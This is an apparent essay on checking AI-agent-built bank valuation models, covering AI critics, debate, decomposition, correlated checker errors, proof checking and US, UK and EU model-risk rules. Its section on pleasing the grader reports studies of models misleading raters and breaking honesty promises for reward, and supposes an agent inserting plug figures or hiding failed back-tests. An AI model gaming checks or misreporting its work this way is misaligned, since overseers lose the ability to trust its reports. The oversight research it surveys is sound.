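An agent has valued a company's business at 2,000 and subtracted bank debt of 500 to value the shares at 1,500. It assumed perpetual growth of 3%, but the expert would have chosen 2% after some research. It also overlooked the 300 that the company owes its pension fund. At 2% growth the business is worth 1,667, so the shares are worth 1,667 − 500 − 300 = 867 and the agent's figure is 73% too high. The expert has to approve the workbook or send it back, and doesn't yet know about either problem.

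### An AI critic

The simplest method is to give a second AI system the workbook and the company's accounts, and ask it for a list of suspected faults. Each entry gives a cell, a fault and the evidence for it. For example, the system might report that the workbook never subtracts a deficit of 300 shown in the pensions note to the accounts. The expert, or anyone else, can then check that claim in minutes by opening the note, without having to find the omission first.

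However, the list may leave out real faults and include false ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that critics have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but have also invented problems.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all eleven together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. The missing pension debt is also an omission, but Litvak's reviewers saw only the altered papers, while a critic that has the accounts can compare them with the workbook.

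Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and only seven per paper matched a planted error. Some of the other comments were presumably right, since the original papers had faults too. Still, anyone who spent five minutes on each comment would need more than four hours per paper.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference, measured both kinds of mistake in finance. Its benchmark contains 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 errors. The language model GPT-4o inserted the errors, following examples from finance experts, and five experts checked them. Some errors, such as the date 30 February, take only general knowledge to spot. Others are misused financial terms or citations of the wrong law. The hardest require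 reasoning across a document, as when the text gives the growth in passenger numbers as 10.9% and a table gives it as 5.7%.

The researchers scored each model by its F1, which combines precision (the share of its alarms that are right) with recall (the share of the errors that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o had the highest overall F1 in the main test, at 48%. Two second-year finance students, who reviewed a sample of 100 documents, averaged 64%.

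| Type of error | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o F1 | Students' precision | Students' recall | Students' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 39% | 79% | 52% | 83% | 61% | 70% |
| Financial knowledge | 43% | 52% | 47% | 85% | 45% | 59% |
| Reasoning | 28% | 57% | 38% | 85% | 44% | 58% |

GPT-4o found more of the reasoning errors than the students did, but about seven in ten of its flags were marked wrong. A flag counted as right only if it also named the correct type of error, so some of those marked wrong had still identified a real error. The students raised few false alarms but missed more than half of the reasoning errors. In principle, the two could work well together, because an AI critic can list many possible errors and a person can reject the false ones.

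All the models did worse on long documents, and none scored above 10% on bond prospectuses. The main tests date from May 2025, and newer models would probably do better. GPT-5 scored 53% on a set of 56 English documents. But the benchmark leaves out balance sheets and income statements, because checking them often means going through years of earlier data, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can check a valuation workbook.

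The format of the critic's answer may also matter. *The Correlation Cascade* (2026), an anonymous working paper, includes a conceptual error about the capital asset pricing model, a standard way of estimating the return that shareholders require. AI evaluators missed the error in all 30 trials when they had to answer in a fixed format, but caught it in 24 of 25 when they could write freely. This is only one error, but a firm can easily let its critic write a memo before it fills in a form.

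### A debate before a human judge

An expert who doubts a critic's claim has to decide alone whether it is true. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides who is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

In the valuation, one debater defends 1,500 and the other attacks it. The attacker points to the pension deficit, and the defender replies that the 500 of debt already includes it. The attacker then cites the row where three bank loans add up to exactly 500. The expert can reject the valuation after checking only that row of the workbook.

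Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which they assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61% to 60%. The adviser lowered accuracy most when it argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, and only 49% of those judgements were still right at the end.

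*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each debater made three arguments of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but did not improve with a single adviser (51% before and 49% after). Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

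An accuracy of 58% is still far too low for approving valuations, since guessing between two answers would be right half the time. The participants were laypeople reading short arguments on unfamiliar subjects, and a finance expert with access to the accounts should do better. Replacing the person with an AI judge is not a safe alternative. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

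Earlier studies reviewed by Carro and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and was less reliable otherwise. An expert without time to read a 200-page annual report is in a similar position to those judges, but can look up any page that a debater cites.

But all these experiments used claims with a known answer. The pension debt is that sort of claim, but on the growth rate each debater can cite a respectable forecast, and the expert may side with the more persuasive debater.

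### Splitting the valuation into parts

A third method breaks one hard question into many easy ones. Whether the shares are worth 1,500 depends on whether the business is worth 2,000 and whether debts are 500. The value of the business depends in turn on next year's cash flow, the discount rate and the growth rate. The splitting continues until a person or an AI system can answer each question in a few minutes, for example by matching one figure to one line of the accounts.

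The verdicts have to be very reliable because there are so many of them. If a valuation has 40 parts and each verdict is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

Checkers who each see only part of a workbook can also miss errors in how the parts fit together. If the workbook discounts shareholders' cash at the average return for shareholders and lenders, a checker who sees only the cash and another who sees only the rate will both approve, although the two figures do not belong in the same formula. He and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they tested several smaller models. The best instructions for checking a whole document gave an average F1 of 31%, against 29% for the best instructions for checking it in pieces, a gap they attribute to errors that span distant passages.

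Splitting the workbook also produces no question about the pension fund, because the fund isn't in the workbook. The expert has to start from a list of what a valuation should contain and add a question for each missing item.

### Several independent rebuilds

Rebuilding a model takes a person many hours, but agents can do it with little human effort. The expert can give five agents the same accounts and the same request, without showing them the original workbook, and then compare the results to see where they differ.

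Suppose three agents value the shares at 1,500, one at 1,200 and one at 1,167. The agent that reached 1,200 differs from the majority only in subtracting a pension debt of 300, and the expert can confirm from the accounts that this is correct. The agent that reached 1,167 differs from the majority only in assuming growth of 2%. No document can settle which growth rate is right, but the disagreement shows the expert that the rate needs research. If that research supports 2%, the expert can make both changes and value the shares at 867, a figure that none of the five agents reached.

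Taking the most common answer would have produced 1,500. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a vote can discard correct answers. The most common answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

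So a single rebuild that differs from the others is worth investigating, and agreement among rebuilds is weaker evidence that a model is correct than it looks. If all five agents had overlooked the pension fund, the expert would have had no difference to investigate.

### When the AI system is usually right

A test with an adviser who is right only half the time is a poor model of an office where the agent is usually right and everyone knows it. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early test that was closer to that situation. They had non-experts answer difficult questions with the help of a chatbot, and the pairs did better than either the people or the chatbot alone.

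Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed that experiment in *Confirmation bias* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the chatbot's when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things that the AI system does not.

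Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the chatbot was right on 75% of them, and told participants that it was right most of the time. In the first experiment, 192 people answered 55% of the questions correctly unaided and 71% after talking to the chatbot, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. Seeing arguments for both sides did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions that the chatbot got wrong.

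The second experiment gave its 106 participants better conditions than most reviewers have. They could spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same AI system whose answers they were checking. Participants with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in the system's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Both experiments used models from 2023, but better models might not fix this, because people have more reason to defer to a system that is right more often.

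Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked people to judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and individual people on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while the majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

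The researchers then tried several ways to help people with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence raised individual accuracy from 69% to 73%, and with this help the combined system reached 91.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict produced no significant gain, because people followed it even when it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments did not help either.

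This suggests that a critic should show the expert the pensions note and the cell where the debt is missing, but withhold its own verdict. A message that the valuation is "95% likely to be sound" could do more harm than good. The best information to show may also change as raters gain experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after they had practised, showing the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing the full analysis with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

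Experts can also miss mistakes in an AI checker's report. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings.

### A widening gap in ability

In most of these experiments, the people could at least follow the subject. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had AI systems of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other. They rated the systems with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should win about 91% of the points against the weaker one.

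They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Across a total gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. The rates fell when the overseen systems were stronger.

The games are too artificial for these percentages to apply to a bank, but they suggest that a method that works with this year's agents may fail with next year's. If a firm planted 20 faults and its assisted reviewers found 15, it would need to repeat the test after switching to a better agent.

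### Shared blind spots

Every method in which one AI system checks another assumes that they make different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each approve a share p₁ and p₂ of faulty models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both approve:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated. If the checkers are equally accurate and their mistakes always coincide, it is 1. If each checker misses 20% of faulty models, the formula simplifies to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Out of 1,000 faulty models, the first checker misses 200, and the table shows how many of those the second one catches.

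| Correlation (ρ) | Both checkers miss | Second checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.26 | 82 | 118 |
| 0.36 | 98 | 102 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

The two middle values come from one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, in which AI models judged whether statements were true. The correlation averaged 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At 0.36, the second checker catches 80% of all faults but only 51% of those the first missed.

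Choosing a checker from a different developer may help only a little. In the same test, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Using a more accurate checker helps more than switching families. In the example, replacing the second checker with one from the same family that misses only 10% of faults would reduce the shared misses from 98 to 63.

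*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models tended to have more of their mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies.

Adding many checkers does not solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about as much information as two independent votes. In Litvak's figures, AI reviewers' mistakes also seem to overlap. The best reviewer missed 29 planted errors. The other ten together caught 22 of these, but they would almost certainly have caught all 29 if their mistakes had been unrelated. Extra critics are still well worth a few dollars when someone follows up each of their findings.

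A firm can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model two statements, exactly one of which is true. An expert could ask two checkers, separately, whether the workbook subtracts every debt and whether it leaves one out. If both checkers answer yes to both questions, they share at least one mistake. But the test will miss the omitted pension debt if both checkers consistently answer that the workbook is complete.

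### Learning to please the grader

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that an agent's faults are accidental, but training can also shape them. An agent that is rewarded when its work is approved may learn to win approval. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed an early example of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After training on human approval, the models became better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

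Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model aims to do good work or only to get a high score in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Models with these two aims behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work, so the researchers separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents which said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents that said the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

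A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so whether the later version kept the promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. These were unreleased versions doing programming tasks, and the trend was weaker in some other tests, so the result does not show that the agents banks use behave this way.

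If an agent tailored its work to the checks it expected, its workbooks would be most reliable where the reviewer looks. An agent that expects the reviewer to test whether the balance sheet balances could insert a plug figure to make it balance. If it also expects someone to read the pensions note, it would include the pension debt. Passing the usual checks would then be weak evidence that the rest of the workbook is sound, and the expert would learn more from checks that the agent could not predict.

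This pressure remains when experts use AI helpers, because developers can train agents on a critic's approval as easily as on a person's, and the agents may then learn what the critic overlooks. Debate might be less vulnerable. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that training with debate reduced this kind of gaming compared with a standard method, but they also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit their judge.

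### What a proof checker can certify

In mathematics, people can already trust AI work that is far too long to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People don't have to read those lines, but they do need to confirm that the final theorem is the one they wanted and that the checking program works. A persuasive but invalid step fails the check, so it doesn't matter whether the proof's author was trying to please anyone.

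Software can protect part of a valuation in the same way. It can recalculate every formula, confirm that the balance sheet balances and compare each opening balance with the audited accounts. It can also catch some errors of method if an expert first writes down the rule, such as that cash flows belonging to shareholders must be discounted at the return shareholders require. A rule that the workbook must subtract every debt in the accounts would catch the missing 300, provided the software could recognise a pension deficit as a debt.

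No such rule can establish that 3% is a reasonable growth rate. The software would confirm the arithmetic for 2,000 at 3% growth and for 1,667 at 2%. An AI assistant can collect economic forecasts and the growth records of similar companies, which may persuade the expert that 2% is the better assumption. But both rates are predictions, and only the company's later cash flows can show which was closer.

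## The view that models should be judged by their results and limited in use

Long before AI agents began writing models, bank supervisors had to deal with models that few people could follow. A large bank runs many such models, and neither its directors nor its supervisor has time to rebuild them all. Supervisors have therefore tended to accept that nobody needs to follow every step of a model, provided the bank tests it against actual outcomes, limits its use, and names someone responsible for it.

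Consumer lending shows this approach at its best. Suppose a bank uses an AI-generated credit model to choose 1,000 borrowers and lends each of them 5,000. The model predicts that 2% of them, or 20 people, will default within a year. The bank decides in advance to withdraw the model if 30 or more do. If the true default rate is 2%, the bank has only about a 2% chance of withdrawing a sound model by mistake. If the true rate is 4%, the faulty model has only about a 4% chance of surviving. (Both figures assume that borrowers default independently of one another, which stops being true in a recession.)

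The mistake costs the bank about 100,000 if it recovers nothing from defaulters, because 40 people default instead of 20. Nobody has to read a formula or work out what kind of fault caused the defaults to measure this loss. The test is also harder to game than a reviewer's approval, because polishing the workbook has no effect on whether borrowers repay.

### The US guidance on model risk

In 2011, US regulators set out their expectations for banks' models in guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

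Both versions rely on what supervisors call effective challenge. In SR 26-2, this means critical analysis by experts who know enough to find a model's weaknesses, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious error but cannot delay the deal has not provided effective challenge.

The experts' work includes validation, which has three parts. One is judging a model's conceptual soundness, for which they examine its design, including the main assumptions and the choice of data. They can study the theory behind the model, but the agencies accept that interpretability measures or "benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in some cases. An interpretability measure might show how much the predicted chance of default rises when a borrower's income falls by 10%. A benchmark might be a simpler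 model's prediction for the same borrower. Neither requires anyone to follow the whole calculation, though a benchmark is weak evidence if the same agent wrote both models.

The agencies note that when a model depends heavily on expert judgement, outcomes analysis (the comparison with later results) also helps to show how good that judgement was. The same is true of an agent's judgement, such as its choice of a 3% growth rate, if the bank can wait for the outcome.

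Monitoring continues after approval, because a sound model can stop working when customers, products or markets change. A bank may then rebuild the model or apply an overlay, a manual correction to its output.

SR 26-2 lets banks put more weight on results and comparisons when a model's workings are hard to follow, but it does not tell them to ignore those workings. This flexibility also matters when a bank buys a model from a vendor that keeps its code secret. The bank should still learn what it can about the design, but it has to rely more on checking whether the model remains accurate.

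Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent business need prevents this, the agencies suggest restricting the model's use or watching its performance more closely. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, advises banks to use unvalidated models infrequently and to set a deadline for finishing the validation. That advice may be hard to follow once an AI agent can write a model in an afternoon and validation still takes weeks, because many more models will be awaiting validation, each with a business team that wants to use it.

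How much scrutiny a model gets depends on what the agencies call materiality, which combines the model's purpose with the size of the decisions based on it. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. Capping a model's use therefore reduces both the possible loss and the amount of checking. If the bank later raises the cap, it needs to do the checking it skipped.

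*Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the 2011 guidance with the revised version, SR 26-2. The 2011 guidance told banks to review every model at least once a year and suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their work. SR 26-2 sets no timetable for reviews and contains much less about independence. The agencies state that failing to comply with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so poorly that it becomes unsafe.

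A bank that already validates its models well can use this freedom to concentrate on the ones that matter. But a bank could also approve an AI-generated model, never compare its forecasts with outcomes, and face no criticism for that alone. This weakens the case for trusting results in place of understanding, because the case depends on someone collecting the results.

### Where an AI-generated model falls

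In footnote 3, the agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the guidance. They say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The guidance's principles still apply to traditional statistical and quantitative models, and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

The footnote leaves open whether a traditional model is in scope when an excluded agent writes it. Suppose an agent writes the code for a VaR model, and the bank then runs that code every evening without the agent. The most natural reading is that the VaR model is in scope even though the agent is not, since otherwise a bank could take a model out of scope by having an agent rewrite its code. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data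 into estimates, and that definition does not depend on who wrote the model.

The reading is less certain if the agent stays involved, for example by choosing new inputs each evening, rewriting a formula when markets move, or adjusting the final figure. The bank could then argue that the agent itself produces the estimate, so the whole arrangement is out of scope. CRA observes that agentic systems often contain traditional models, which makes the boundary less clear.

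Many workbooks that agents produce may be out of scope for a different reason. The agencies exclude "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". A DCF applies a financial theory, so a complex one probably counts as a model even in a spreadsheet. A three-statement forecast that mostly adds, subtracts and carries balances forward might not count, even if a bank relies on it to approve a large loan.

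SR 26-2 offers banks little help in assessing an AI agent that develops a model, even when the model itself is clearly in scope. Under the guidance, the developer's judgement is a source of risk, and the bank should examine the evidence behind it. A human developer can explain why they rejected another method, but an agent's explanation may be wrong. The guidance doesn't recommend measuring how often the agent makes mistakes, although this would help the bank decide how closely to check the agent's next model.

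The agencies recognised that they had left a gap. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), which accompanied the guidance, states that they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information about model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. More than seven months later, the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, listed no such request. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that examiners had meanwhile begun to ask about AI during routine bank examinations.

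In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. It suggests that controls should be stronger where failure could have worse consequences. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only helps draft internal documents.

This is sensible as long as the bank looks at what happens to the draft. A valuation may determine whether the bank's client spends 2 billion, even if the agent that drafted it cannot buy anything. The framework also lets a bank consider the degree of human oversight when it classifies risk. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, the bank may classify the agent as low-risk because of a check that does very little.

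The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework treats certain principles of model risk management as instructive for AI agents, so in practice examiners may ask about an agent much as they would about a model. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

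### Other regulators and the human in the loop

CRA reports that Britain and Canada are bringing AI into their model-risk rules, while the United States has left part of it out. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied five principles that grew out of the 2011 US guidance. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and mitigants, which include restrictions on a model that performs poorly. Canada's definition of a model covers almost any algorithm that turns data into an output, so a three-statement workbook that falls outside SR 26-2 as simple arithmetic could count as a model there.

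The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed 12 practices in June 2026 in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It describes them as a menu and not an international standard. One is to choose more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or otherwise to consider compensating controls. Others are to test and monitor performance, and to match human oversight to the risk and autonomy of each use. As in SR 26-2, a bank that can't explain a system may rely more on testing and restrictions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported that the FSB issued its final version in October.

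Officials at the Bank of England and the FSB have become doubtful about the usual alternative, a human in the loop who approves each output before anyone uses it. Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives at both institutions thought keeping overall accountability was more important, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, later told a European Central Bank forum that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

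Their doubts fit the evidence on complacency, and they also reflect how much work checking takes. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes a person two minutes to check, the bank needs more than 40 people working eight hours a day to check them all. It is much cheaper to test a sample, track the overall results and hold a manager responsible for the process.

That reasoning applies less well to the largest AI-generated models. A bank may value only a few takeover targets a month, so a person can spend days checking each valuation. The bank also makes too few similar decisions to learn quickly whether the process works. A rule designed for 10,000 small decisions could therefore remove a useful check on these few large valuations.

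The FSB's June report also considered using AI to monitor AI, as The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes. In its *Response to Consultation* on the draft, the company Certavixx Technologies accepted the idea, provided the monitor is independent of the system it watches. It argued that if both use the same model or data, effective challenge disappears without anyone noticing. AI checkers make overlapping mistakes, which supports that concern, although the company has a commercial interest in the kind of assurance it recommends.

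Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. They don't generally have to approve every decision, but they need to know enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. A good record of results would not satisfy this requirement by itself.

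However, the article covers only two main financial uses: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. It would not normally apply to a company valuation, a bank's VaR model or a business loan. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to apply these duties from 2 December 2027. According to CRA, that agreement still needed formal adoption in July.

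The strictest rule on human understanding covers decisions that banks and insurers make thousands of times and for which they can collect plenty of results. The models that are hardest to test against outcomes mostly fall under non-binding guidance.

### How long the results take

Outcomes analysis works only if the results arrive in time to be useful. Even for a VaR model, which can be checked against a new result every trading day, a year is often too short to judge the model.

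A 99% VaR model that produces exceptions (losses larger than its VaR figure) at twice the proper rate should average five in 250 trading days instead of 2.5. If the days are independent, its chances of having exactly zero, one, two, three or four exceptions are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%. These add up to a 44% chance that it stays in Basel's green zone. Its chance of reaching the red zone is only about 3%.

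A longer test distinguishes correct models from faulty ones much more reliably. Over 1,000 trading days, about four years, a bank could allow up to 14 exceptions. A correct model would then pass about 92% of the time, and one with twice the proper rate of exceptions would pass only about 10% of the time. But the bank would have to depend on the model for four years before getting the result, and it might well have replaced the model by then.

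Trading strategies take much longer to judge. Investors often measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns). A strategy that earns an average of 5 percentage points a year more than government bills, with a volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

To see whether luck could explain that return, an analyst divides the average return by its standard error, the typical amount by which such an average misses the truth. Over T years the standard error is the volatility divided by √T, so the result, called t, is

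t = average excess return / (volatility / √T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

A worthless strategy will have a t-statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so analysts often use 1.96 as a threshold. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would reach it after (1.96/0.5)² = 15.4 years if it earned its true average return. But its returns over those years are about as likely to fall below that average as above it, so it has only a 50% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, the bank would have to wait about 31 years.

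| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an even chance of reaching t = 1.96 | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Using daily returns does not speed this up. Over 15.4 years there are nearly 3,900 daily returns instead of 15 yearly ones, but the average daily return is tiny compared with how much daily returns vary. The two effects cancel out, so t is the same.

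An agent also makes the wait harder because it can rewrite a model so easily. If it replaces the strategy every year, no version will ever have a 15-year record. The bank can test each new version on past data, but the agent may have chosen that version because it did well on the same data. Suppose the agent tries 100 worthless strategies on ten years of prices, and each has a 2.5% chance of a t-statistic above 1.96. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. The agent can then present the winner's excellent back-test without mentioning the other 99 strategies.

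The bank can protect itself by logging every version the agent tries, or by counting only results that arrive after the agent has finished. The later results are also safer because the agent's training material may include which shares rose over the past ten years, which would give even a strategy tested only once on those years an unfair advantage.

A more promising way to save time is to judge the agent instead of each model. If the agent forecasts next year's revenue for 100 companies, the bank can compare all 100 forecasts with actual revenue within a year or so. It could learn whether the agent is usually too optimistic and check later forecasts accordingly.

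But the 100 results contain less information than 100 independent results would, because a single recession can make most of the forecasts too high. If the correlation between any two forecast errors is 0.2, the average error is only as informative as the average of 100/(1 + 99 × 0.2) = 4.8 independent errors. The record also covers only next year's revenue, so it would provide little evidence about whether the agent should have assumed perpetual growth of 2% or 3%.

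### Limits and capital during the wait

Supporters of this view don't need to claim that results arrive quickly. They can reply that the bank should use the model cautiously until they do, and hold enough capital to survive if the model is wrong. (Capital here means the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and lenders lose anything.)

The reply is strong for ordinary errors in VaR. If daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution and a model has twice the proper number of exceptions, true volatility is only about 13% higher than the model's estimate. The Basel standard requires capital of at least 1.5 times the bank's own estimate of its market risk, and raises that multiplier to 2 if the model falls into the red zone. The multiplier of 1.5 would already cover a 13% error several times over, so it matters less that the back-test often misses it.

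A limit can do the same for a trading strategy. Suppose a bank restricts the strategy with the Sharpe ratio of 0.5 to 10 million. In a year two standard deviations below average, the strategy would lose 15%, or 1.5 million, which a large bank can easily afford while it waits for results.

The limit is expensive if the strategy is good. With 100 million invested, the bank would expect to earn an extra 4.5 million a year, so waiting 15 years would cost it more than 67 million in forgone profit. Its managers will probably raise the limit after two or three good years, when the expected t is still below 1 and the record could easily be luck.

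Some decisions can't be made gradually. A buyer can't acquire a tenth of a company's headquarters as a trial, but it can make part of the price depend on results, in an arrangement called an earn-out. If the buyer expects growth of 2% and the seller expects 3%, the buyer could pay 1,667 now and up to 333 later if cash flow grows fast enough. They then don't have to agree on a growth rate today. However, the two forecasts are so close in the early years that one unusually good year could trigger the payment even if the buyer was right.

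Limits also have to apply to the whole collection of models. Suppose one agent writes 50 lending models, and the bank limits the loss on each to 10 million. If all 50 contain the same mistaken assumption about house prices, the bank could lose 500 million while every model stays within its limit. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider this aggregate risk, which arises when models share assumptions, data or methods. A bank that lets one agent write most of its models has more of this risk, even if the models look unrelated.

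### Losses too rare to appear in the record

Limiting a model's use while waiting for its results works best when a faulty model produces many small losses. It works much less well when the model makes money in most years and loses a great deal in a rare bad one. Banks and investors can easily create this pattern of returns, for example by selling insurance against a market crash.

Suppose an agent designs a strategy that earns 5 in a normal year and loses 300 in a crash, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. On average it loses money:

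0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 300 = −1.1 a year

Yet the strategy has an 82% chance of going ten years without a crash. Its record would then show a profit of 5 every year, with no volatility. Any test based on average return and volatility would rate it outstanding. The results would seem to confirm the model, and the bank would have every reason to raise its limit.

A long record without a crash is weak evidence that crashes are rare. Even if the chance of a crash were 26% a year, ten years would pass without one about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 2%, the bank would need about 148 years without a crash in an unchanged market.

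Counting exceptions in a back-test has a similar weakness, because it ignores the size of each loss. If the VaR is 10 million, a loss of 11 million and a loss of 500 million each count as one exception. A model could have only two exceptions in a year, well within the green zone, and the losses could still bankrupt the bank. The multiplier of 1.5 would not help, because it works only if the bank's own estimate of its risk is roughly the right size.

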